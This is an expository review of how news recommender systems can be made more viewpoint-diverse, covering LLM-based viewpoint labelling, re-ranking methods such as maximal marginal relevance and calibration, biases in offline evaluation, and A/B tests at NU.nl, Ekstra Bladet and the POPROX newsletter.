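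*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained PhD students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and considerably more often than the crowd workers did. The models and the students had trouble with the same texts, and clearer instructions helped both.

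For a publisher, this makes the instructions at least as important as the choice of model. Suppose an article quotes the mayor and the tenants equally but ends with the tenants. The editors have to decide whether to label it neutral or opposed, however good the model is. The publisher could also run several models and send editors only the articles on which the models disagree.

Vague labels work less well than specific ones. In *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), people and language models rated articles on several editorial values. People agreed less about an article's diversity than about its relevance across borders, and the models tended to rate diversity lower than people did. A specific question such as "Does a tenant speak in this article?" is likely to get more consistent answers than "How diverse is this article?"

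### Why "for" and "against" are not enough

Stance labels would group the refugee charity with the party leader because both oppose the shelter, even though the charity wants homes for the families instead and the party leader wants a referendum. A recommender that balanced articles by stance could replace one with the other without changing the measured balance.

Fadda, Motta and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints*, avoid this by labelling claims instead of articles. They applied their method to British coverage of immigration from the summer of 2023:

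1. A language model finds each statement in an article, whether quoted or paraphrased, and records who made it. This produced 766 claims about immigration.
2. A language model proposes a list of viewpoints, which people help to refine. One viewpoint, "Immigration as a Management Issue", is neither for nor against immigration.
3. Software looks up the speakers in Wikidata and adds a short description of each.
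4. A language model, trained further on this task, assigns each claim to a viewpoint.

The best version scored 91.7% on F1, a measure that falls when the model misses claims that belong to a viewpoint or adds claims that don't. The benchmark had only 402 claims on one topic, so a publisher would need to test the method again on housing or taxes. The descriptions improved the results, but they might lead a model to label politicians by their party's position even when they disagree with it. Still, this is the most promising approach for normative diversity, because each label records both what someone said and who said it. One set of labels could therefore support both Representation and Alternative Voices.

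A labeller that is accurate overall can still be wrong about most of the articles it assigns to a rare viewpoint. Suppose 20 of a site's 400 articles on the shelter argue for ordinary homes. The software correctly labels 90% of those 20, but it also gives the label to 10% of the other 380. That makes 18 correct labels and 38 wrong ones, so only about a third of the 56 labelled articles actually argue for ordinary homes. A recommender could then fill its quota for this viewpoint with articles that never mention it. Editors should therefore check a sample of the articles with each rare label, because these errors barely affect the overall accuracy figure.

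Vrijenhoek advises against off-the-shelf language models because a publisher neither controls nor fully understands them, whereas everyone can see what is wrong with a crude rule and improve it. This objection applies however accurate the models are. A publisher can partly address it by running a model on its own computers, keeping the same version, and publishing the model's instructions and error rates, but it still could not fully explain why the model labelled a particular article as it did.

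### Asking the public what matters

Labels for viewpoints and speakers don't show whether an article is important. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, propose asking the public to judge this, and plan to do so in Australia:

1. They collect every article that News.com.au, a popular commercial site, publishes in one month, with its headline, picture, author and date.
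2. Software describes each headline by how famous the people in it are (measured by Wikipedia page views), how emotional it is, how unusual its wording is and how much it resembles clickbait.
3. The software groups similar articles, and the researchers take a sample from every group.
4. A nationally representative panel reads a short description of the public interest. Each person then rates some of the articles for personal interest, public interest and narrower kinds of public value.
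5. A model learns how the ratings relate to the headlines' features and to the raters' backgrounds and civic attitudes. It then predicts scores for other articles.

After further testing with users, a recommender would use the scores as weights when it reorders a list. Suppose a murder trial report scores 0.9 for relevance to a reader and 0.3 for public value, while an article on the shelter vote scores 0.6 and 0.9. If public value counts for 30% of the total, the trial report ranks higher, with 0.72 to the shelter article's 0.69. At 40%, the shelter article ranks higher, with 0.72 to 0.66.

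Public broadcasters already do similar things. The Dutch broadcaster NPO uses an app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. At Swedish Radio, journalists mark whether their own stories serve public service goals. Relying on a survey reduces the influence of journalists, even though they know what is in the story.

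Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published, so they had no evidence that headline features can predict public value. These features alone seem unlikely to distinguish a dull headline about a planning rule that affects thousands of tenants from a dull one about a company's new logo.

A representative panel's average score also mostly reflects the majority's views. If the 70% of residents who oppose the shelter rate the refugee charity's article 2 out of 10 and everyone else rates it 9, the average is only 4.1. Meese and Herbertson want to protect minority views by producing separate scores for groups with different civic attitudes. But if opponents of the shelter get lists weighted by other opponents' ratings, they will rarely see the charity's article. Public-value scores can help a publisher separate important news from trivia, but the publisher still needs a target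 for who gets heard.

### What the public datasets lack

Researchers outside news organisations mostly depend on four public datasets, which van Drunen and Vrijenhoek compared:

| Dataset | Site | Period | Article text | Information about readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | MSN News, mainly US news | Six weeks in 2019 | Expired links | Reading history |
| Adressa | Norwegian local newspaper | Three months in 2017 | Expired links | City, device |
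| Globo | Brazilian news portal | Two weeks in 2017 | None | Region, device |
| EB-NeRD | Danish tabloid | Six weeks in 2023 | Full text | Reading history, postcode, sometimes age and gender |

None of these datasets has viewpoint labels, and only EB-NeRD includes the article text that software would need to add them. MIND's links to its articles have expired, so nobody can repeat the RADio pipeline from its first step without a saved copy of the articles.

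News makes up only 30% of the articles in MIND and about 22% in EB-NeRD. MIND also puts all political news in one category, so the categories can't show whether a reader prefers one party, or even one country's politics.

No dataset covers an important election. Ekstra Bladet chose a period without one for its dataset because elections can make readers behave unusually. But a lack of diversity could do the most harm during an election. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite a study of the 2022 Danish election in which Ekstra Bladet's recommenders led people to read more soft news.

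Commercial companies own all four sites, so researchers can't use these datasets to study how a public broadcaster's audience behaves. The datasets also cover periods too short to study gradual change, such as whether readers become more tolerant. In MIND, only 20% of visits come from people who used the site at least five times.

### What European law could do

Several European laws give people access to data, but van Drunen and Vrijenhoek find that none of them covers what researchers need to build a diverse recommender:

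| Law | What it opens up | Why it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | Reuse of data from public bodies | Exempts public service broadcasters |
| Data Act | Data from connected devices, and some data for public authorities | Doesn't cover news sites |
| Digital Services Act | Large platforms' data, for research into their effects | Probably doesn't allow researchers to build alternatives |

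The European Commission also set aside €8 million in 2022 for a "media data space" where organisations can share content and audience data. Common standards would make it easier to test a recommender on several datasets. Merging the datasets would be less useful, because readers behave differently on sites with different layouts.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that governments should do more, because states are the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and commercial publishers have little reason to pay for data that mainly helps others. Public service media are the best candidates to provide this data because they have varied content, their own recommenders and often a legal duty to inform everyone. National governments regulate these organisations, so the EU can do little directly, but the European Broadcasting Union could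 coordinate them. Several countries would need to take part, since Danish and Spanish news, for example, cover different parties and minorities.

This plan is sensible, and EU law does not prevent a broadcaster from starting now. A useful first dataset would cover an election campaign and include full articles with viewpoint labels that editors have checked.

### Recording ethnicity and political opinion

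Better labels can also put people at risk if a database listing which speakers are Roma, gay or refugees leaks or a hostile government demands it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, sexual orientation and political opinions. Organisations generally need a specific justification to process it, such as explicit consent or the fact that the person has clearly made the information public. Countries can make exceptions for journalism, but these may not cover a file of speakers' ethnicities that a publisher keeps to adjust its recommender.

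A publisher can reduce the problem by labelling a speaker's role in the story instead of the person. The label "Asylum seeker describes life in a shelter" repeats information in the article and needs no name. The journalist could add this label when filing the story, which would also solve the problem of anonymous speakers. Labelling by role would miss the ethnic-minority shop owner if the article doesn't mention the owner's background, but guessing it from the owner's name would be worse.

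Readers face a similar risk, because a site has to know which side they have read to show them the side they haven't, and this can reveal their politics. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek call MIND's lack of information about its users "commendable from a privacy perspective", even though it prevents researchers from checking whether a recommender works equally well for different groups. They accept that privacy may sometimes outweigh the need for data on what marginalised groups read.

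A site can limit the risk by working out which side is missing each time it builds a list, without saving a label such as "opponent of the shelter". It could ask a few hundred volunteers for their backgrounds to check whether its recommender fails minority readers, and publish only the totals. This is safer than guessing every visitor's ethnicity.

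## Ranking articles for both relevance and diversity

A publisher that can score articles for relevance and label their viewpoints still needs an algorithm that uses both to build a list. Most methods keep the existing recommender and re-rank its output, reordering the articles it has already scored so that the list is diverse as well as relevant.

Suppose a recommender has scored seven articles for the reader from the shelter example, who follows football and has read only opponents of the plan:

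| Article | Topic | Position on the shelter | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup final report | Football | – | 0.90 |
| Cup final player ratings | Football | – | 0.85 |
| Shops fear losing customers | Shelter | Against | 0.80 |
| Tenants: nobody asked us | Shelter | Against | 0.70 |
| Mayor: the town must do its share | Shelter | For | 0.40 |
| Charity wants homes, not a shelter | Shelter | Homes instead | 0.30 |
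| National museum reopens | Culture | – | 0.25 |

If the list has room for four, relevance alone selects the top four rows.

### Spreading articles apart

The simplest method groups the articles by topic, sorts each group by relevance, and takes the most relevant remaining article from each group in turn. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes an implementation for the Dutch news site NU.nl. If the original ranking has ten sports stories, followed by three on politics, two more on sport and one on the economy, a list of six becomes sport, politics, economy, sport, politics, sport.

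NU.nl has only six topics, so the method often had to include topics that a reader cared little about. The second article from a topic was also often very similar to the first. Taking turns by subtopic would not have helped, because readers whose favourite topic had many subtopics would still have got a list dominated by that topic, which the editors considered unacceptable.

Maximal marginal relevance avoids topic labels. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it for search results and text summaries. It builds a list one article at a time, each time adding the article with the highest score:

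Score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × similarity to the most similar article already chosen

The weight λ runs from 0 (only relevance counts) to 1 (only similarity counts). With λ at 0.5, the cup final report goes first. If the player ratings have a similarity of 0.9 to the report, they score 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.9, or about −0.03. The article about shops goes second because it has nothing in common with the report and scores 0.40.

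NU.nl also tried the reverse approach, which starts with twice as many articles as the list needs and removes the most redundant. The software adds up each article's similarity to all the others, deletes the one with the highest total, and repeats until the list is the right length. It doesn't consider relevance after the initial selection. Suppose it starts with the top six articles in the example, and the mayor's column shares the most words with the other shelter articles. The column's total might be 1.9, against 1.5 to 1.7 for the other three shelter articles, so the software deletes it first. It might delete the tenants' article next.

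With plausible similarities between the texts, the methods produce these lists:

| Method | List | Positions on the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | Final, ratings, shops, tenants | Against |
| Topics in turn | Final, shops, museum, ratings | Against |
| Maximal marginal relevance | Final, shops, museum, tenants | Against |
| Removing the most redundant | Final, ratings, shops, charity | Against, homes instead |

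None of the lists includes the mayor, the only supporter of the plan. The charity's article remains in the last list only because of its wording.

These methods would be more useful for normative diversity if they used different labels. For example, alternating between viewpoints instead of topics would give each viewpoint equal space, as the deliberative model requires. In the Ekstra Bladet data, a customised version of maximal marginal relevance reduced inequality between party categories from about 0.88 to 0.27, close to the 0.25 of Li and colleagues' target mix. But choosing articles that differ from each other can only make a list more even. A publisher that wants to show viewpoints in proportion to their support, or to give a marginalised group twice its usual share, has to specify a target.

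### Aiming for a target mix

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, reviewed 53 papers on matching lists to a target. Most use some version of this objective:

Score of a list = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × divergence from the target

Relevance here is the sum of the articles' scores. The target mix usually comes from the reader's own history, as with the Calibration metric. Matching that history cannot introduce a viewpoint the reader has always avoided, and it can make the list less diverse if the history is narrow. The method becomes normative when a publisher replaces the history with a mix chosen by its editors.

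Suppose the editors want a quarter of the list to oppose the shelter, a quarter to support it, a quarter to argue for ordinary homes, and a quarter to be about something else. To keep the arithmetic simple, let divergence be the share of the list that would have to change to match the target. (The distance used in RADio would work too.) At each of these three values of λ, the best of all possible lists is one of the following:

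| List | Relevance | Divergence | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final, ratings, shops, tenants | 3.25 | 0.50 | 1.38 (best) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Final, ratings, shops, mayor | 2.95 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.03 (best) | 0.39 |
| Final, shops, mayor, charity | 2.40 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.48 (best) |

At 0.5 the reader gets the same articles as before. At 0.6 the article about the mayor replaces the one about the tenants, and at 0.8 the article about the charity replaces the one about player ratings.

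Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a λ of 0.5 as considering relevance and diversity equally, but it has no effect here because the relevance of four articles can total as much as 4, while the divergence cannot exceed 1. If the publisher averaged the relevance scores instead of adding them, a λ of 0.5 would select the last list. A value of λ therefore means little by itself, and editors should choose between the lists that different values produce.

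A publisher can also pursue several targets at once. In *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) used two targets for the POPROX newsletter: each reader's usual mix of topics, and the mix of domestic and world news that the Associated Press had published that day. They gave the domestic and world mix a weight of 0.6, topics 0.25 and predicted preference 0.15. They found these weights with an automatic search that rated 60 random combinations. The researchers themselves decided how to calculate the rating, giving 40% to accuracy and 30% to each target.

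Scoring every possible list would take too long, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten articles from 100. Most systems therefore add one article at a time, always taking the one that improves the score most. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that a version of this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score. But *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) shows that a common objective based on KL divergence can be negative for the method's list and positive for the best one, so no such guarantee can hold for that objective.

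Re-ranking also cannot promote an article that isn't among the candidates, which are typically the 100 most relevant articles. If the charity's article ranks 150th for relevance, no value of λ will bring it into the list.

An algorithm that builds each reader's list separately also tends to leave rare viewpoints out of every list. As in the participatory example, a 5% share of a short list rounds to zero articles.

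### Meeting the target across all readers

A publisher can avoid this by applying the target to all readers' lists together. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, propose a method called NAILS, which multiplies each article's predicted click probability by a correction:

Correction = target share of the article's category / share the model currently gives that category

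The method then rescales each reader's probabilities to add up to 1 and blends the corrected and original versions using a parameter λ.

Suppose a site has two readers. The model gives sport 80% of the probability for one and 40% for the other, and news gets the rest, so the overall mix is 60% sport and 40% news. If the editors want half of each, they multiply the sport probabilities by 0.83 and the news probabilities by 1.25. After rescaling so that each reader's probabilities add up to 100%, the first reader gets 73% sport and the second 31%. Both get more news than before, but the first still gets more sport than the second. The overall share of sport is 52% rather than the intended 50%, because rescaling each reader separately partly undoes the correction.

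Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on topic categories in the Ekstra Bladet data. When the target was based on the mix of articles editors had made available, NAILS brought the combined lists closer to it than an established greedy method did. Individual lists hardly changed, with their average KL divergence from the target falling from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, compared with 0.50 for the greedy method. Drawing articles at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable, reduced the divergence to 2.06 even without correction. NAILS therefore suits a publisher that wants a fair overall distribution of attention, but not one that wants each reader to see several sides.

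Kruse and colleagues also tried a target that gave every category equal space. Dattawad and colleagues point out that a uniform target imposes its own normative stance. A target that copies the mix of categories in the article supply also imposes one.

### A random walk with a target

Li and colleagues' D-RDW, short for "diversity-driven random walks", applies the target while selecting articles from the whole pool. It works like this:

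1. Draw a network that links each reader to the articles they have clicked. Link each article that nobody has clicked yet to the readers of the three most similar articles.
2. Start from one reader and take three random steps: to an article they clicked, to someone who clicked it, and to an article that person clicked. Articles that such walks reach more often are more relevant.
3. Remove articles the reader has already opened.
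4. Choose 20 articles that exactly match the target and have the highest total relevance. Editors can replace relevance with another quality, such as how new the articles are.
5. If no selection matches, allow longer walks, which reach more articles. If that fails too, find the largest smaller list that keeps the proportions and fill the remaining places at random.

For example, suppose a reader has clicked articles X and Y. Only one other person has clicked X, and that person has also clicked Z. A walk from the reader to X, then to the other person, and then to Z has a 1 in 2 chance at each step, so the chance of following this path is 1 in 8.

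Editors can state the target in ordinary terms, such as "three of the 20 articles should mention only opposition parties". They can also see why an article appears in the list, which is much harder with a neural network.

A diversity target can require a larger share of some kind of article than the newsroom publishes. Li and colleagues wanted three of every 20 recommended articles to mention both government and opposition parties, but only about 18 of the roughly 4,400 available articles (0.41%) did. Every reader's three articles had to come from those 18, however poorly they suited the reader.

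D-RDW and neural recommenders with a greedy re-ranker both matched the target's balance of parties and tones. D-RDW had clearer advantages in energy use and overlap between readers. Preparing it took about 3 watt-seconds, while training the neural models took 327 to 523. Its Fragmentation score was 0.39, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the re-ranked neural models, so more readers saw the same events, as the deliberative model requires.

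The test provides little evidence of how much this diversity reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues reported accuracy only for the underlying models, before re-ranking. D-RDW scored 0.554, where random guessing would score 0.5, and none of the others exceeded 0.565.

### Why offline tests show a loss

Researchers usually use an offline test to measure how much relevance is lost by making recommendations more diverse. In this test, a new algorithm ranks articles for past visits and gets a higher score for placing the articles that readers clicked near the top. Diversity tends to lower the score, partly because of how the test works.

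Suppose the old recommender showed the reader both football stories and the articles by the shops and the tenants, and the reader clicked on the shops' article. An algorithm that ranks the shops' article first gets full marks, while one that ranks the charity's article first and the shops' second loses marks, even if the reader would have preferred the charity's. The old recommender never showed the charity's article, so the log contains no click on it and the test counts it as unwanted.

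*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) concludes that such tests give a new model a higher score for behaving like the old one. Showing people random articles would produce fairer data, but few publishers would risk annoying their readers. Another option is to weight each click by how unlikely the old system was to show the article. If it showed the charity's article to 1 reader in 50, a click on it counts 50 times. A handful of chance clicks can then decide the result, and weighting cannot help if the old system never showed the article.

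Jadidinejad and colleagues instead grouped clicks by how often the old system had shown the items, and evaluated the models within each group. On two datasets outside news, this improved agreement with a randomised test by 14% and 40%.

The bias may also explain why diversity sometimes appears to improve accuracy. NAILS predicted clicks better than the original recommender when its target was the mix that editors had made available, and generally worse when the target was equal shares. Readers could click only on what editors had made available, so a list with a similar mix probably had an advantage.

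Some of the measured loss may still be real, because many readers do prefer football to a column by the mayor. An offline test cannot distinguish articles that readers dislike from articles they had no chance to click. Of the papers that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed, 88% relied on offline tests and only one reported a live experiment.

### When variety costs nothing

Accuracy scores can also penalise diversity by counting articles that a reader has no time to open. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the trade-off can disappear if readers open only a few of the listed articles.

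Suppose that on each visit a reader wants either football, with probability 0.7, or politics, with probability 0.3, and the recommender must pick two articles without data on which. If an article's relevance is the probability that the reader wants it, two football articles have a total relevance of 1.4 and one of each has 1.0, so an algorithm that maximizes total relevance picks two football articles. But on 30% of visits, that list contains nothing the reader wants. One of each is better for someone who will read only one article, because the list always includes the topic they want.

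In practice, an article may disappoint even a reader who wants its topic. Suppose each article on the right topic has a 50% chance of satisfying the reader. For a list of five, the possibilities include:

| Football articles | Politics articles | Expected number of satisfying articles | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.75 | 68% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.55 | 81% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.35 | 84% |
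| 2 | 3 | 1.15 | 79% |

A standard accuracy measure favours five football articles, but a reader who needs one good article is best served by three and two. Each extra football article adds less than the last, because an earlier one has probably satisfied the reader already. Peng and colleagues write the value of a list as

p₁h₁(a₁) + p₂h₂(a₂) + …

where p is the probability that the reader wants a topic, a is the number of articles on it, and h(a) is the value of those articles to a reader who does. Variety pays when h rises more and more slowly.

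The best amount of variety depends on how article quality is distributed. For a reader whose interests are 70% football and 30% politics, the best long list has the same mix if quality follows an exponential distribution, where better articles are steadily rarer. If a few articles are worth far more than the rest, the best list contains more than 70% football, because the next football article could always be one of the exceptional ones.

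The topic the reader wants less often can even fill most of the best list. Peng and colleagues compare this to a grocery shop, which gives more space to ice cream than to milk because customers are fussier about ice cream. If a political article satisfied a reader interested in politics only 20% of the time, while a football article still satisfied a reader interested in football 50% of the time, politics would fill about three-quarters of a very long list.

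The model assumes that a reader wants exactly one topic at a time and finds the best article wherever it is on the list, and most of its results are for long lists. On a real site, many readers look only at the top few articles, so a publisher should not rely on the exact proportions. The general conclusion that a reader's second interest should get some space, even if the first is stronger, is more robust.

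### A view the reader never wants

Peng and colleagues' argument supports variety within a reader's interests, but it gives no reason to show an article the reader will never want. If the probability that the reader wants the charity's article is 0, the term for such articles in the formula is 0 however many of them the list contains. Each one takes a place that an article about football or politics could have filled.

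The formula can still help to estimate how much such a place reduces the chance of satisfying the reader. Giving the charity one of the five places in the example lowers that chance from 84% to 76%. In a list of ten, it lowers the chance only from 97% to 96%, because the other nine articles nearly always include something good. Publishers may therefore find it easier to lengthen a list than to argue over its five places, provided that readers look far enough down. But publishers still have to base the decision to include the charity on their democratic purpose.

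A publisher should also be careful about treating a probability as 0, because the estimate comes from past clicks. A reader who has never seen an article by refugees has had no chance to click on one. Showing the reader a few would test whether they are actually uninterested.

### Recommenders that write the headline

Some newer systems, called generative recommenders, have no scored list to re-rank. Instead, a language model reads the headlines a person has opened and writes the headline it predicts they will open next. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (Ishihara, 2026) tested one by training Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

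Ishihara gave the model 193,815 different headlines and compared each answer with the article that readers had most often opened next. Readers' choices included 101,026 different headlines, while the model produced only 20,689. One partly garbled headline made up 13% of its answers and appeared in response to stories as unrelated as Chinese New Year travel and job cuts at Twitter.

The likely cause is memorisation. A popular article's headline appears many times in the training data, so the model learns it and reproduces it for many different stories. Headlines that readers had opened more often were more likely to be memorised, and memorised headlines appeared more often in the output. Both correlations were modest, at 0.2 to 0.33, and don't prove causation. Ishihara also had the model always choose the most likely next word, which reduces variety.

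Training on data in which no target headline appeared twice nearly doubled the number of different headlines, to 39,479. But this filtering left only a hundredth of the data, and exact matches with readers' choices fell from 2,461 to 81. The headlines also became more similar in meaning, so they did not cover a wider range of subjects.

Ishihara suggests giving less weight to old viral headlines during training, restricting the model's output to headlines of current articles, and then re-ranking the results to meet minimum shares for topics and viewpoints. A publisher could have the model generate a list of several dozen current articles and re-rank those to meet the minimum shares. However, if the model keeps producing the same popular stories, the list will contain few minority viewpoints for the re-ranker to promote.

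## Testing what diversity costs in clicks and satisfaction

An offline test can't show what readers would do with a more diverse list, so researchers and publishers have tested such lists on real readers. They usually run an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a recommender and compares their behavior. If the groups are large, a clear difference in clicks between them is almost certainly due to the recommender.

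The usual alternative to a diverse list is a recommender that ranks articles by predicted interest. The loss from choosing diversity therefore depends on how many extra clicks such a recommender brings in and how much it narrows the range of news.

### What personalisation earns

The largest test, reported in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2020), took place on a German news site that had over 20 million visitors a month, sold no subscriptions and earned most of its income from advertising. Editors set the order of the roughly 80 articles on the home page. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly either kept the fourth article or replaced it on each visit with one an algorithm had picked for that reader. The algorithm combined the reader's past clicks with what other people were currently opening.

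In a simple comparison of all visits, the slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when it was personalised than when editors filled it. But when the economists compared each reader's personalised visits with their other visits, the personalised slot got about 4% more clicks, and total clicks rose by about 1%. This comparison leaves out people who came only once, for whom the algorithm had no personal data. The editors did better for readers with up to five earlier visits, the two were about level at ten, and the algorithm's lead stopped growing at around 50. A quarter of the site's users came three times or fewer.

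A programming error provided evidence for this result. It limited the system to data from 2017 for the first six days of January 2018, and the personalised slot did worse each day as the data aged. The editors also had an advantage during surprising news, such as sudden turns in Germany's coalition talks.

A 4% gain on one slot amounts to about one extra click per 1,000 visits. Claussen and colleagues estimated that automating the whole page would earn $18,270 a month in advertising, compared with $7,200 for a data scientist's salary and benefits. They assumed that all clicks would rise as much as those on the fourth slot. If total clicks rose by only the 1% they measured, the same calculation would give about $4,900, although that 1% came from changing a single slot.

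Publishers report much bigger gains. Gupta's (2025) *How Denmark's Ekstra Bladet used AI to boost subscriptions by 35%* reports that after the newspaper added six personalised rows of articles to its home page, readers opened 110% more free articles and 38% more paid ones, and 35% more visitors became subscribers. Aftenposten reports in IJNet's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* that click-through on its personalised positions grew by about 25% in a year, compared with 4% the year before, when those positions were not personalised.

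Neither account mentions a control group for these figures. A new page design or a busy year for news could explain part of the growth, so the German test is better evidence, even though it changed very little of the page.

### What personalisation does to the mix

Claussen and colleagues also measured how concentrated each reader's clicks were, by squaring each topic's share of their clicks and adding up the squares. Someone who reads only politics scores 1, and someone who clicks equally on politics and sport scores 0.5. Personalisation raised the score by 5% for clicks on the fourth slot and by 0.5% for clicks on the other slots. For a reader whose clicks are 80% politics and 20% sport, a 5% rise would change the split to about 83% and 17%.

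The change was similarly small on a Danish tabloid's site during the 2022 general election. Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg (2024), in *Algorithmic agenda-setting*, compared 63,721 readers who got personalised recommendations with 16,051 who didn't. The personalised group saw softer news and a narrower range of topics, politicians and issues. Part of the effect was indirect, because people also changed what they read elsewhere on the site. Einarsson and colleagues warn that even a small effect could matter if it consistently gave some kinds of politician more exposure than others.

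Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) found the opposite at another established news organisation, where modest personalisation increased click-through, content diversity and the share of the publisher's articles that readers were shown.

These results can all be true, partly because a site can become more varied overall while each reader's list becomes narrower. Suppose a front page shows everyone the same five articles on five topics. If a recommender instead gives half the readers five football stories and the other half five political ones, the site shows ten articles instead of five, but each reader sees only one topic. A publisher therefore has to measure variety in each reader's list as well as across the site.

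The choice of recommender also affects diversity. Ekstra Bladet ran more than 50 A/B tests and found that some systems favoured stories that were already popular, while others rarely surprised readers with anything new. Kasper Lindskow, who heads AI at the newspaper's parent company, told Gupta that two systems can bring in the same readership but affect the flow of news differently. A publisher can then pick the more diverse one without losing readers. Comparing existing models is probably the easiest step towards a more diverse site, and it requires no re-ranking.

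### Four versions of a list at NU.nl

For two weeks in January 2025, Verachtert and colleagues divided the readers of the Dutch site NU.nl into four equal groups. One group got articles in order of relevance, and another got the method that takes topics in turn. The other two got lists from which software had removed the most redundant articles. For one of these groups, the software measured redundancy with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two articles and gives rare words more weight. For the other, it used BERT, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, even if they use different words.

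| Version | Click-through rate | Average similarity within a list | Usual number of topics in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Topics in turn | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Redundant articles removed, TF-IDF | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |
| Redundant articles removed, BERT | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |

Rotating through topics reduced the click-through rate by 7.5%, or by 5.8% in an hour-by-hour comparison of the groups. Removing redundant articles with BERT raised the rate by 2.6%, while using TF-IDF instead made practically no difference.

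More topics did not mean more clicks, probably because taking topics in turn often adds some that a reader cares little about. For example, Verachtert and colleagues found that the topics-in-turn and TF-IDF versions recommended about the same amount of sport, but readers' clicks on it differed substantially. They suggest that taking topics in turn put sport in front of everyone, while the TF-IDF version showed it mainly to people who like it. The BERT result, however, fits Peng and colleagues' argument that a reader who wants one good article gains little from a fifth similar one.

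The test is large, since NU.nl's three recommendation boxes get about four million views a day, but its results call for some caution. The researchers analyzed every hour as a separate comparison, although many of the same people came back hour after hour. If one group happened to have more habitual clickers, it would do better in most hours for that reason alone. The published click-through rates are also roughly twice those calculated from the paper's own traffic figures, which are 6% at most for any of the boxes, so the researchers must have counted views differently in the two places. This shouldn't affect the ranking of the four versions if the researchers counted views the same way for all four.

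Most of the clicks came from a box in positions 9 to 13 of the home page, below eight articles that editors had chosen, so readers had already passed the main news of the day. The same change at the top of the page might lose or gain more clicks.

None of the four versions accounted for viewpoints. Removing similar texts can even delete one side of an argument, as happened with the mayor's column in the shelter example.

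### Readers didn't notice the variety

In March 2025, NU.nl asked readers what they thought of its personalised "For you" page. Everyone got the BERT version in the first week and the relevance-only version in the second. After 20 seconds on the page, a pop-up asked them to rate two statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | BERT version | Relevance only |
|---|---|---|
| The articles are relevant to me | 3.69 | 3.38 |
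| The articles provide a rich variety | 3.48 | 3.67 |

The diversified list seemed more relevant but, if anything, less varied. The difference in relevance was statistically significant, while the difference in variety was just short of significance (p = 0.059). The caption of the results table gives p = 0.95, but this looks like an error because the test statistic in the text fits 0.059.

Only 182 people answered the survey in the first week and 184 in the second, fewer than 2% of those who got the pop-up. The two versions also ran in different weeks, so a dull week of news could have lowered the second set of ratings. The survey is weak evidence that diversity pleases readers, but it gives some reassurance that diversity didn't annoy them.

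Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, in *More of the Same*, tested a stronger change on 166 paid participants. Each person saved at least five articles from a feed of current news and came back 48 hours later. Half then got a feed in which 70% of the articles resembled the ones they had saved, and the other half got a feed in which 30% did. The first group said 71% of their articles felt familiar, compared with 36% in the second, but both gave their feeds nearly the same diversity score (3.80 and 3.82 out of 5).

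The more familiar feed did not lead to higher satisfaction or a better opinion of the recommendations, but it did hold people's attention better. Clicks fell between the two sessions in both groups, and fell more in the group with the unfamiliar feed. Most researchers would call this difference significant (p = 0.045), although Kasangu and colleagues describe it as not significant.

Readers on the Dutch test site described earlier were no better at noticing how varied their topics were. This should reassure a publisher that worries about complaints, but the publisher also can't expect much credit for diversity unless it tells readers about it, and it can't rely on them to report a narrow list.

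### Domestic and world news in a newsletter

Sun and colleagues ran their experiment on POPROX, the research newsletter, from May 18 to June 22, 2025. They assigned 120 American readers to three groups of 40:

- The first group got articles that matched their usual topics.
- The second group's lists also followed the day's balance of domestic and world news at the Associated Press.
- The third group got the same kind of list as the second, but a language model rewrote some of the headlines and summaries to connect them with the reader's interests.

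The balancing reduced divergence from the agency's mix of domestic and world news by 97% in the second group's newsletters and by 92% in the third's, compared with the first group's. It also reduced the divergence in what people clicked, by 93% and 92% respectively.

These percentages make the change look larger than it was, because the first group's lists were already fairly close to the agency's mix, with a divergence of about 0.06. If the agency published equal amounts of domestic and world news, a newsletter with a 67–33 split would have roughly that divergence, and a 97% reduction would bring the split to about 53–47. That is still a worthwhile change. It also shows that people will click on a different mix of news when offered one, at least when the articles suit their usual topics.

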